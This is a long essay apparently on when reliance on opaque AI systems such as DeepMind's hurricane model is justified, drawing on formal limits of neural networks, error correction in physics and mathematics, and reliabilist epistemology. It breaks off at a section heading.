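# Trusting AI Systems Without Guarantees: Successful Use and Error Correction as Grounds

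## What it means to trust an opaque system without a guarantee

In deep learning, programmers make software by fitting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, to examples instead of writing out the rules the software will follow. People use these systems to read medical scans, translate documents and forecast storms. They can almost never prove that a system will be right in every case, and they rely on it because it has worked so far. When that is a good enough reason is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and what makes a belief reasonable.

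Hurricane forecasting is a clear example. The US National Hurricane Center began using a deep-learning model from Google DeepMind in its official forecasts in 2025. That October, as the storm Melissa strengthened in the Caribbean, its forecasters set the official track slightly toward the eastern side of the range of model predictions. They explained at the time that they were "giving credence to the AI model solutions" because those models had provided the best track guidance that season. An earlier bulletin had noted that all 50 runs of the DeepMind model showed a major hurricane, and the center forecast one too. Melissa reached Category 5, and Michigan Public (2025) reported that the DeepMind model had predicted both the path and the intensity correctly.

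A year later the model did well again, though not on everything. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that conventional models first predicted Hurricane Isaias would head toward southeastern Louisiana, while the DeepMind model predicted from the start that it would head for the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore. The Center's blended forecast, which combines several models, was better on the storm's strength. Nobody can explain either outcome. The meteorologist Michael Lowry told Meszaros, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right," and the same is true when they get one wrong. The hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy admitted that this made him somewhat uncomfortable.

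Even the model's record is in some dispute. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, put the model ahead of the Center's own track forecasts for a second straight season. The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* says that over many storms the official forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model. Lowry compares only track forecasts, which may explain part of the disagreement. But suppose the record is as good as Lowry thinks. Forecasters still relied on a process they could not inspect when lives were at stake, and the reason they gave was its past success. Were they justified?

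### How the system comes to be opaque

A traditional hurricane model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and solves physical equations to predict what comes next. A deep-learning model starts from the same state but contains no equations of the atmosphere. Its developers begin with a network whose internal numbers, called weights, are more or less arbitrary. They give it a past state of the atmosphere, compare its output with the weather that followed, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times, using records that the National Weather Service describes as global and spanning decades.

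Training produces a long list of numbers. Anyone with access can read them, but none is a rule such as "a storm turns north when the ridge beside it weakens". The programmers wrote the training procedure and the arithmetic that turns an input into an output, but not the forecasting behaviour, and no document describes that behaviour.

Philosophers call such a system epistemically opaque to its user. Paul Humphreys, writing about computer simulations in 2009, defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t when X does not know, at t, all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning roughly those that matter to whether its result is right. The process is essentially opaque if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) finds it unclear what the definition counts as an element. If we divide the computation into a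 few large stages, a scientist can examine the result of each, and the process is no longer opaque. If we divide it into single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek revised the definition in 2018, calling a process opaque when a person cannot survey all the steps of the justification, which Beisbart takes to mean that the person cannot check them by hand.

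By that test, a physics-based hurricane model is as opaque as DeepMind's, since both perform far more arithmetic than a person could check. Beisbart's own proposal better explains why forecasters still feel a difference. He considers a method opaque to the extent that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. A meteorologist cannot check the supercomputer's arithmetic but does know which equations it solves and why people believe them. The neural network does not yet have a comparable account, though the National Weather Service expects research to supply a fuller one within a few years. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also lack such an account. According to Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026), neither their users nor their engineers can currently follow in real time the steps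 that lead to an output.

### Reliance, trust and justification

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform as needed. On most philosophical accounts, trust requires more. Durán and Pozzi (2025) survey these accounts in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* and describe trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which different authors identify with responsibility, commitment or good will. For example, a patient whose doctor misdiagnoses her may feel betrayed and can fairly demand an explanation, but if her car fails to start, she is only disappointed, and it would be odd to want an apology from it.

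Durán and Pozzi also separate trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing being trusted. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without any medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her throughout. So widespread confidence among users does not show that a system is trustworthy. Some philosophers deny that an AI system can be an object of trust, but even if they are right, the forecasters' problem remains, because it is about reliance. "Trust" below means justified reliance, except where an author requires more.

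"Justified" is ambiguous too. Two forecasters might both believe that a storm will hit the Panhandle because a model predicts it. One has studied the model's errors over two seasons, while the other copied the track off a screen without considering whether the model was reliable. An internalist about justification holds that only the first forecaster's belief is justified, because only she can give a reason for it. An externalist looks at how the beliefs were formed, so if the model is reliable, both may be justified, even if the forecasters can't defend them. If the model's two good seasons were luck, an internalist can still call the first forecaster reasonable but unlucky, while an externalist must say that neither belief was justified, even though neither forecaster could have known about the luck.

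Opacity is a serious problem for an internalist who wants reasons drawn from the model's workings, but an externalist can almost ignore it. The Hurricane Center's bulletin on Melissa fell in between. It gave a reason anyone could examine, but that reason concerned the model's record rather than its workings.

### Three things called a guarantee

People who ask for a guarantee may mean different things. The strongest guarantee is a proof that a system's output will be correct for every input in a stated range. Mathematicians and computer scientists produce such proofs for some programs.

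A statistical bound is weaker. Testers draw cases at random from the population the system will face, count the errors, and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate with, say, 95 per cent confidence. If a thousand random cases produce no errors, that limit is about 0.3 per cent. The limit is valid only if the sampling is random, and hurricanes fit that assumption badly. A season brings few storms, forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to go wrong together, and next year's storms are not a random draw from last year's.

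Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) advertises forecasts that can give an extra day of warning. The developer's claim may well be true, but it describes what the model can do and doesn't commit the company to anything about any particular storm.

Proofs that a system is correct on every input are rare in deep learning, partly because they require a mathematical definition of "correct". Such a definition is feasible for sorting a list but very hard for giving "a helpful answer" or identifying "a tumour". If the output is a prediction, such as a weather forecast, no proof about the program alone could be enough, because the prediction's correctness depends on what happens later. Even with a clear definition, there are far too many possible inputs to test one by one, and a trained network lacks the designed structure that a proof about ordinary software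 can follow.

Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt, and Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs do. These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they leave open whether someone can prove something useful about a particular one. They therefore don't settle whether an AI system can have a guarantee, though people sometimes cite them as if they did.

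Trusting a system because it has worked before raises the problem of induction, which David Hume set out in the eighteenth century. We expect a method that has worked in every case so far to work in the next, but this assumes that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. The only support for that assumption is that it has held in the past, which is itself an inference of the same kind. The problem applies to bridges and bread as much as to neural networks, so it is not by itself a reason to single out AI. There may still be a difference of degree. The equations in a physics-based model have passed tests in a huge variety of circumstances besides hurricanes, whereas the DeepMind model depends much more directly on new storms behaving like old ones.

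### Two formal limits

Some mathematicians have gone further and proved that certain guarantees are out of reach in principle. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (2022), studied the reconstruction of an image from too few measurements, as happens in a fast MRI scan. In symbols,

y = Ax + e,

where x is the unknown image with N entries, y holds the m measurements (m < N), A describes the scanner's sampling and e is noise. A network takes y and returns an estimate of x. It is accurate if the estimate is close to x, and stable if a small change in y changes the estimate only a little. Older theorems establish that neural networks can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, so wherever a stable solution exists, a stable and accurate network exists too. Trained networks are often unstable all the same. In one test,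 tiny disturbances to the measurements completely deformed the images that an MRI network called AUTOMAP produced.

To find out why, Colbrook and colleagues turned to three standard optimisation problems that select a sparse solution, one with mostly zero entries, that fits the measurements. They were generous to the training algorithm: it may consult approximations of A, of the measurements and of the right answers, to any precision it likes. Choose any whole number K greater than 2 and any number L of training samples. Then there is an infinite class of problems, all well-conditioned (small errors in the input do not blow up), for which suitable networks exist and yet the following hold together:

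- No training algorithm can produce a network correct to K digits, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above one half.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, but no fixed amount of training data is always enough for it.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 2 digits from only L samples.

The obstacle is missing information, not a shortage of computing power. Vegard Antun told the University of Cambridge that however good the data, "you can never get the perfect information" needed to build the network. A numerical experiment supported this. For a class with K = 3, two kinds of network trained on 8,000 samples missed the true solution by about 0.003 and 0.0026, and these errors stayed the same as the input data became about a million times more precise.

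How much this matters depends on K. If K is 6, four correct digits are easy to get, and few users would miss the sixth. The paper also has a positive result, which gets less attention. Colbrook and colleagues give an algorithm that builds a provably stable network when the sampling meets a condition that prevents it from confusing two different sparse images. The network's error is at most a constant multiple of δ + e⁻ⁿ, where δ limits the noise and the image's departure from sparsity, e is here the base of natural logarithms, and n grows with the number of layers. This is a guarantee in the strong sense, for a stated range of inputs. Stability alone is easier to achieve, since a network that always outputs zero is perfectly stable. One network that the team trained on noisy data withstood their disturbances well, but it erased the small text "Can u see it?" when they added it to an image.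 *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) extends the negative result to classification, where training can lead to unstable networks even though stable and accurate ones exist.

The other result is from *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, in which Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and able to reason at human level all at once. They call a system accurate if it never gives a false answer, though it may abstain. A group of people trust it if each of them assumes that it is accurate. It reasons at human level if, for every problem that a human can provably solve, it has some chance of giving the solution.

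The proof adapts arguments by Gödel and Turing. Suppose a system A judges whether programs halt, and a program G asks A about G itself. If A outputs "halts", G runs forever; on any other output, G stops at once. An accurate A can never output "halts" for G, because that answer would be false, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to conclude that G halts, which is a correct answer that A can never give. Training a successor to handle G does not help, because someone can write a new G for the successor. Panigrahy and Sharan show that even a system whose probabilities need only be roughly right, if it always finishes its own computation, must abstain on some program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99.

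The human advantage is smaller than it looks, because the person's proof only assumes that A is accurate. If she trusts A because of its record, her conclusion about G is no more secure than that record. The theorem also treats "trust" as simply assuming that A is perfect, and the Hurricane Center doesn't treat any of its models that way.

Neither result gives an error rate for any system in use. Panigrahy and Sharan call theirs a worst-case result and note that a system it covers could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Matthew Colbrook told the University of Cambridge that AI mistakes are fine in some situations but are a problem in "areas where you need a guarantee". Reading both papers would not help a forecaster decide whether to believe the track for Isaias, but she would learn that more data and better training will not always produce a guarantee, so in many cases she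 will need some other reason to rely on the system.

There are four main positions on what could support trust in an opaque system without a guarantee. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, and Durán's computational reliabilism applies this to opaque algorithms. Pragmatists judge a method by how well it works in use and by whether its users stay ready to correct it. The verification-based view is that people should check the output by means that do not depend on trusting the system, such as a program that checks every line of a proof. The fourth position is that past success is not enough, because a good record can omit the cases where the system will fail.

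## How science and mathematics find and correct their errors

Physicists tested Newton's laws for more than two centuries, in every circumstance they could think of, before they discovered that the laws do not always hold. In *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, Scorzato uses this example to argue that no amount of testing can guarantee that a scientific assumption will hold in the future. There is also a logical reason for this, which is that infinitely many models fit any set of measurements to a given accuracy, and for any new prediction, some of those models yield it. Scientists therefore need assumptions that the data do not determine, and every estimate of how wrong a theory might be depends on those assumptions.

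Even a mathematical proof starts from unproved axioms, and the people who write and check it make mistakes. Science and mathematics earn trust largely because scientists and mathematicians find and correct errors, though they do this much better in some areas than in others.

### Statistical and systematic error

Suppose someone weighs a parcel many times on a scale whose reading jumps about by roughly 10 grams. Each reading is

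reading = true weight + b + ε,

where ε is the random jump and b is a constant fault in the scale, say 50 grams from a bent spring. If the jumps are independent and have a typical size σ, their effect on the average of n readings is about σ/√n. A hundred weighings bring it down to 1 gram and ten thousand to 0.1 gram. The 50 grams stay exactly where they were.

The jumps are a statistical error, which Scorzato defines as one whose source has a known statistical distribution. Every other error is systematic, whether it comes from a distorted instrument, an unbalanced sample, an inaccurate model or a badly fitted parameter. Even random noise counts as a systematic error if nobody knows its distribution. More data of the same kind reduces a statistical error by a calculable amount but doesn't reveal a systematic one. To estimate a systematic error, scientists have to add assumptions about what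 might have gone wrong, and they can then ask what supports those assumptions.

Scientists have some good ways to look for such a fault. They can calibrate the scale with a certified one-kilogram weight, which reveals the 50-gram error at once, although the result covers only the day of the test. Another team can replicate the measurement with its own equipment, which helps unless both teams use the same make of scale. Someone can also use a different method, such as calculating the parcel's weight from the volume and density of its contents. Two methods with little in common are unlikely to be wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

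### The neutrinos that seemed to outrun light

Physicists built the OPERA detector, in an underground laboratory at Gran Sasso in Italy, to study how neutrinos change from one type into another. Neutrinos are particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. Those sent to OPERA came from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, 730 kilometres away, so the team could also measure their speed. In September 2011 the team announced that the neutrinos were arriving about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) sooner than light would have. CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos* gave their speed as 20 parts per million faster than light and called for independent measurements, because many earlier searches had found no departure from Einstein's theory of relativity. The team's spokesman, Antonio Ereditato, said that months of checks had found no instrumental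 effect that could explain the result.

The team had been careful. It had recorded more than 15,000 neutrinos, so the statistical error was small. It knew the distance to within 20 centimetres, which light covers in less than a nanosecond, and had corrected for the Earth's rotation during the flight, a 2.2-nanosecond effect. Each end of the path had a GPS receiver and an atomic clock, and the Swiss and German metrology institutes had checked the link between them. But GPS signals do not reach the underground hall at Gran Sasso, so the time signal had to travel down 8.3 kilometres of optical fibre to the detector's master clock, and the team had to subtract the delay. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011), which the team corrected in 2012, gives the delay measured in 2006 as 40,996 nanoseconds, with an uncertainty of one nanosecond.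 A check with a portable atomic clock in 2007 gave the same result.

Suspicion fell early on the statistical method. CERN made the neutrinos from pulses of protons that lasted 10,500 nanoseconds, and nobody could tell when in a pulse a particular neutrino had set out, so the team had compared the shape of the pulses with the spread of the arrival times. That autumn CERN sent pulses only 3 nanoseconds long, which let the team match each neutrino to its own pulse. The team detected 20 neutrinos, and they also arrived early. This sensible test ruled out the statistical method as the cause, but it could not rule out the fibre or the master clock, because the rerun used both.

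In December 2011 the team measured the fibre delay again and found it 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006. By mid-February it had traced the difference to an optical cable that was not screwed in properly. Too little light reached the converter that turned each light pulse into an electrical signal, so the signal rose slowly and the master clock registered it late. The clock therefore lagged and gave every neutrino a time stamp that was too early. When the team reconnected the cable, the delay returned to within 1.4 nanoseconds of its old value. The team also found that the master clock ticked slightly fast, which made neutrinos look later than they were. *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* (Reich, 2012) reports that the two faults together produced an error of around 60 nanoseconds.

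Muons from cosmic rays, which had nothing to do with CERN, showed how long the cable had been loose. Another detector, LVD, stood about 160 metres from OPERA, and occasionally a muon came in sideways through a thin part of the mountain and crossed both. Its travel time between them should be the same every year, so if the gap between the two time stamps changes, one of the clocks has changed. Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012), in *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, compared 306 such muons from about 1,200 days of data. The gap had shifted by 73 nanoseconds, give or take 9, in August 2008, and it shifted back in December 2011. LVD's own three clocks had stayed in step with one another, so the fault was in OPERA. The two teams had originally looked for coincidences between their detectors to study large showers of cosmic rays.

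The calibration of 2006 and 2007 had therefore been right, and the fault developed later. The cable was loose throughout the period from 2009 to 2011 when the team collected all its neutrino data, so detecting ten times as many neutrinos would have made the result more precise without correcting it. ICARUS, a third detector in the same laboratory, had its own timing system. It detected only seven neutrinos from the short pulses, and they arrived when light would have. In June 2012 CERN announced that four experiments at Gran Sasso, including OPERA, now had measurements consistent with neutrinos travelling at the speed of light. In OPERA's corrected result, the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds early, with a statistical uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of about 8, which is consistent with no difference.

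This episode is a success for self-correction, but it may not be typical. The claim contradicted relativity, and physicists from many places sent the team suggestions. If the same loose cable had shifted a less interesting quantity by a plausible amount, probably no one would have rechecked the fibre.

### How often published findings hold up

Most findings get far less scrutiny than OPERA's. The largest recent attempt to check a broad sample of them is SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioural science papers published from 2009 to 2018. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 of these papers with new data. Their samples were large enough to give a typical replication a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as the original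 one. About 49 per cent of the papers replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6 per cent of the variation, and one of 0.10 explains about 1 per cent.

The safer conclusion is that the published effects were too large. It would be wrong to conclude that half of the findings are false, because the replication rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent depending on which of thirteen criteria of success Tyner and colleagues used. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested such criteria numerically on studies like those in SCORE and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information to determine whether the replication succeeded. Methods that pool the two and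 correct for bias in the original rejected the hypothesis of no effect in 59 to 81 per cent of pairs, but the pooled effects were much closer to the replication than to the original.

Selection is probably part of the cause. Studies that overestimate an effect by chance are more likely to reach statistical significance, and if journals prefer significant results, the average published effect will be too big even when every researcher is honest. Reading another hundred papers from the same journals would not reveal this systematic error, just as collecting more neutrinos would not have revealed OPERA's cable fault. Tyner and colleagues note that they expected some decline because they replicated only positive results.

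Laboratory biology has similar problems. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026), 56 laboratories repeated published experiments that used three common methods. An independent committee accepted the replications of 47 experiments as valid, and the original result was confirmed in 15 to 45 per cent of those, depending on the criterion. The original effects were typically 60 per cent larger than the repeated ones.

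*A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates* (Villaseñor and Nax, 2026) compared 31 replication projects and found no overall trend toward higher replication rates. Villaseñor and Nax also suspect that the people running these projects may favour extreme results when they report, which would be a form of publication bias.

The pragmatist Charles Sanders Peirce held that inquiry corrects itself in the long run, but this can take many years. SCORE published its main results in 2026, eight to seventeen years after the papers it checked. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that groups of people asked to predict which findings would replicate were right more than three-quarters of the time. Many readers could apparently tell shaky results from solid ones, but the shaky results stayed in print until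 someone repeated the studies.

### Why mathematicians trust their axioms

Mathematicians can derive nearly all of modern mathematics from set theory, usually from the axioms called ZFC (Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice). If these axioms contradicted each other, every statement, true or false, would follow from them, so a proof from ZFC would not show that a statement is true. A proof that ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, would therefore be useful. But in 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent theory with a mechanically checkable list of axioms and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. So if ZFC is consistent, its consistency cannot be proved from its own axioms.

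We can prove that ZFC is consistent in a stronger theory, made by adding an axiom that says a certain very large infinite set exists, but then we need a reason to believe that the stronger theory is consistent. A proof within ZFC would have given us little reassurance anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

Mathematicians have worked with these axioms, or close relatives of them, for more than a century, and nobody has found a contradiction. Gottlob Frege's earlier system did contain one. It allowed a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, and Bertrand Russell noticed in 1901 that such a set would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Zermelo's axioms of 1908 blocked this construction. Since then, people have known what a contradiction in set theory looks like, and some have searched for another.

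This is still induction, and the theorems people have proved are a tiny part of what follows from the axioms. But mathematicians are confident partly because they expect they could repair the axioms if someone found a contradiction. They would most likely weaken them, as Zermelo did, and most ordinary mathematics would survive because it needs much less than ZFC.

### How a proof survives its readers

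Mistakes in proofs are a more common worry. In 1993, after seven years working almost alone, Andrew Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's last theorem in a series of lectures in Cambridge. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Newspapers around the world reported the proof. Then, as Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* recounts, a reviewer found a significant flaw. At one step Wiles needed an upper limit on the size of a certain algebraic object, and the method he had adapted did not provide one. He worked on the gap for another year, toward the end with his former student Richard Taylor, until he saw that he could avoid it by using an approach he had abandoned earlier.

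Philosophers have tried to identify the properties of a proof that let readers do this, and Tanswell and Berg discuss three of them in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. A proof is surveyable if a rational agent can understand, review and verify it as a whole. It is transferable, in Kenny Easwaran's definition, if a relevant expert will become convinced of the conclusion just by considering each step. It is fixable, in Joshua Habgood-Coote and Fenner Tanswell's term, if experts could easily correct all its errors without substantial new mathematics.

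Mathematicians do not accept the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime, because its results lack transferability. The test tries a large number against randomly chosen numbers, and each trial has at most a one in four chance of passing a number that is not prime. The chance that such a number passes 50 independent trials is less than one in 10³⁰, which makes the test more reliable than any long human proof. But an expert who reads through the trials must also trust that whoever ran them chose the numbers at random, which the steps do not show. Tanswell and Berg conclude that mathematicians want something besides reliability. Someone who only needs a prime for an encryption key can reasonably use the test.

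Wiles did repair his 1993 argument, but it was not fixable in the defined sense, because the repair took a leading expert a year. Fixability matters more when people want to rely on a proof before anyone has found all its errors. The standard example is the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of all finite groups, which are algebraic structures that describe symmetry. Its proof runs to thousands of pages from many sources, and no single person can survey it. Tanswell and Berg report that even the mathematicians involved believe it contains many errors, but trust it because they think the errors are small and fixable.

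The history only partly supports the experts' claim that the remaining errors are small. Daniel Gorenstein declared the classification complete in 1983, although the argument for one family, the quasithin groups, depended on a manuscript that its author never finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than a thousand pages. Specialists had known where the gap was, and the theorem survived, but the error was not small.

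Why do they feel sure that nothing as large is still hidden? Habgood-Coote and Tanswell point to an inference that the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls coverage-supported justification: if there were a major error, someone would have spotted it by now. Simple arithmetic shows both its strength and its weakness. If each of n independent readers has a chance p of catching the error, it escapes all of them with probability

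(1 − p)ⁿ.

If twenty readers each have an independent one in five chance of finding an error, the chance that they all miss it is about 1 per cent. But if they all skip the same difficult section, they will miss any error in it, however many readers there are.

Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, holds that mistakes are eventually caught when a paper has enough readers, but gives two cases that complicate this. Vladimir Voevodsky, a Fields medallist, found mistakes in his own published and well-studied papers. He remarked that a technical argument by a trusted author that looks like arguments known to be correct is "hardly ever checked in detail". Peter Scholze, another medallist, had doubts about one of his own proofs and noticed that, to his knowledge, every study group working through the material had stopped before reaching it. Readers skip parts of papers, so "someone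 would have noticed" is a good reason to trust a result only when we know that people read the part in question and would have spoken up.

### The Four Colour dispute

The Four Colour Theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to a long list of cases, including 1,482 configurations, and had a computer check them. Nobody could go through the calculation by hand. (Tanswell and Berg are not quite convinced of this, given that the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels.)

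Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that mathematicians had not really produced a proof of the four-color theorem. He argued that none of them had seen one or was ever likely to, and that a computer experiment filled a substantial gap in the argument. He concluded that we know the theorem only from experience (a posteriori), whereas a traditional proof is supposed to give knowledge from reasoning alone (a priori). The program might also contain a mistake, or the machine might malfunction. For example, errors in the mathematician Thomas Nicely's work on prime numbers later led him to discover that early Pentium processors got certain divisions wrong.

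Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that many traditional proofs also rely on an empirical assumption, because they contain calculations that the reader trusts a person to have done correctly. People are worse at routine sums than computers are. This reply seems right about error, and it shows that Tymoczko cannot reject the computer merely because it might fail. It does not answer his complaint that no person grasps the whole argument. But surveyability is a demanding standard, and the classification of finite simple groups fails it too, without any computer. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Live Science that there are papers with 20 authors in which each author understands one part and nobody understands the whole.

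The dispute faded as the checks improved. In 1997 another team published a simpler proof, which still needed a computer, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof, in which a program called a proof assistant checked every logical step. Tanswell and Berg quote Buzzard's advice that "you can choose your level of paranoia" by running the program on another machine and, if that is not enough, formalising the mathematics. Gonthier's work leaves little reason to fear a programming error. No human has surveyed his proof either, so if Tymoczko was right about a priori knowledge in 1979, he is still right, but most mathematicians no longer treat that as a reason to doubt the theorem.

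### What correction depends on

A loose connector, a fast clock and a proof step that needs a limit nobody has established are all ordinary errors. Physicists and mathematicians have met such errors many times and know where to look for them. OPERA's published list of uncertainties, for example, has a separate entry for each part of the timing chain, down to the light sensors. The physicist Matthew Strassler praised the team's detective work but asked why it had not done the decisive checks before announcing the result. His question was fair because checks of that kind were already known, whereas he would have had no check to ask for if no one had ever seen such an error before.

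The people checking the work must also be able to examine its steps separately. OPERA's team could measure one fibre on its own, and Wiles's reviewer could point to one step in the proof. Correction is slower when outsiders cannot examine the steps. In SCORE, other researchers could reproduce the published figures at least approximately for 91 per cent of the papers that shared both data and code, but for only 38 per cent of those whose data they had to rebuild from public sources. Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026), in *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, report a similar gap for 64 recent psychology articles. Independent teams could fully reproduce 58 per cent of them from the final dataset but only 28 per cent from the raw data, because many of the problems arose in the cleaning and sorting before the final analysis.

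The independence of checks matters more than the number of checkers. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a computer-assisted proof of Kepler's conjecture about the packing of spheres. A panel of twelve referees studied it for four years and reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct. They could not check all the computer calculations, and a thirteenth referee with the same limitation would have added little. At Gran Sasso the useful checks came from detectors that had their own clocks and belonged to teams that normally compete with OPERA.

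Finally, somebody has to answer for the mistake. Ereditato and the physics coordinator, Dario Autiero, resigned from their posts in March 2012, after a majority voted no confidence in them but fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove them. Reich reports that Ereditato defended the decision to publish an "uncomfortable" result and let others look for the fault. He had a point, since a team that expects punishment for reporting an honest anomaly may not report the next one. But people who will have to answer for an error also have a reason to look for it early. Riehl thinks mathematics has largely avoided a replication crisis partly because mathematicians take this kind of care and hesitate before they claim to have a proof.

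## Reliabilism: trusting a process that is usually right

Most people who use a scientific result have never checked it, and reliabilists think that they may be justified in believing it anyway.

Alvin Goldman set out the classic version, process reliabilism, in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). To explain why we ordinarily count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, he looked at how they were formed. In his account, a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and a process is reliable if it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Eyesight in good light, memory and careful reasoning mostly lead people to the truth, while guesswork and wishful thinking often do not. A child who counts two apples and two more and believes there are four is justified because counting small numbers usually works, even if she has never wondered why it does.

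One good result does not make a process reliable. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, borrow Goldman's example of an espresso machine. A bad machine can make a good cup by luck, and today that cup tastes the same as one from a good machine. The difference is in what to expect tomorrow:

If a reliable machine made this good cup of coffee, the next cup is more likely to be good than if an unreliable machine made this one by luck.

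None of this requires anyone to look inside the machine, which makes the theory attractive to people who work with opaque systems.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted the theory to computer simulations and called the result computational reliabilism. In their account, if a person believes a statement about a simulation's results because of the simulation, and the simulation is reliable, the belief is justified.

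Under Goldman's theory, a person's belief can be justified without her showing that the process behind it is reliable. Durán and Formanek consider this too lenient for science, where researchers put a lot of work into showing that their methods can be trusted. They agree that a researcher can be justified in believing a simulation's results without surveying its steps. But if she says that the simulation is reliable, she has to give reasons, and the methods behind those reasons have to be reliable too. For example, a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated starts from random positions, so a faulty random-number generator would spoil its results. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reliable methods ends.

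The reasons come from four sources. First, engineers verify a simulation by checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and validate it by comparing its results with measurements. Second, researchers can do a robustness analysis, in which they build several models with different structures and look for a result they all share, since such a result is less likely to come from one model's simplifications. The third source is the history of successful and failed implementations, and the fourth is expert knowledge. Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak by itself, because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification and validation much stronger. They offer no way to measure how much each source adds.

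Not all of this applies to deep learning. DeepMind's hurricane model has no equations for engineers to verify in this sense, so the evidence that it is reliable must come mostly from comparing its forecasts with real storms.

Durán calls the theory externalist, by which he mainly means that the reasons lie outside the algorithm. The user can still know them. Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that an internalist can accept a belief based on a tested system, because the tests are evidence she can cite. A strict externalist would accept untested reliability, which Durán and Formanek don't recommend. The Hurricane Center's bulletin on Melissa, which cited the AI models' performance that season, fits their theory well.

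### Three types of indicator

Durán (2026) extends the later version to machine learning in *Beyond Transparency*. This version defines a reliable system as one whose outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. For a system to meet this definition, people must have designed, coded and maintained it in line with what Durán calls reliability indicators, which he sorts into three types.

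The first concerns technical performance, and includes accuracy, error rates, data handling and the past success of the techniques. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, did badly on such indicators and gave patients overdoses. Its makers had not tested the software enough, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent the overdoses.

The second type of indicator concerns scientific practice, or how well the system incorporates the theories, concepts and expertise of its field. Durán's example is BenevolentAI, whose software links diseases, genes and drugs in a large graph drawn from biomedical data and research papers. In 2020 a team used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for Covid-19. Durán thinks the graph makes this output better justified than the same suggestion from a program that had only found a pattern in data.

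The third type is social. Other scientists debate the outputs, try to replicate them and decide which errors they can tolerate. After the baricitinib announcement, for instance, some researchers warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against other viruses, such as herpes, which could be dangerous for patients with poor immunity. Durán argues that the technical and scientific indicators are not sufficient without this scrutiny. He also cites a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was statistically accurate, but doctors had assumed that the predictions reflected the same standard of care for everyone, when the low risk was partly due to the extra care that asthmatics received.

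Durán takes reliability to be a propensity, meaning what a system would do over an appropriate range of cases, including cases that never arise. A track record is the share of past outputs that were right, and it can differ from the propensity. A fair coin that lands heads five times in a row has a perfect record of heads but a propensity of one half. A hurricane model has a propensity before its first storm, when it has no record. Careful forecasters worry that a model has simply been lucky for two seasons, which would make no sense if reliability were just the record.

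But nobody can observe a propensity, so people have to infer it from the indicators. Durán leaves open how to weigh the indicators and what to do when they conflict, as when a hospital's system has high accuracy but weak links to medical theory. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which defends a related account, objects that computational reliabilism does too little to explain how its indicators confer reliability.

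### The face classifier

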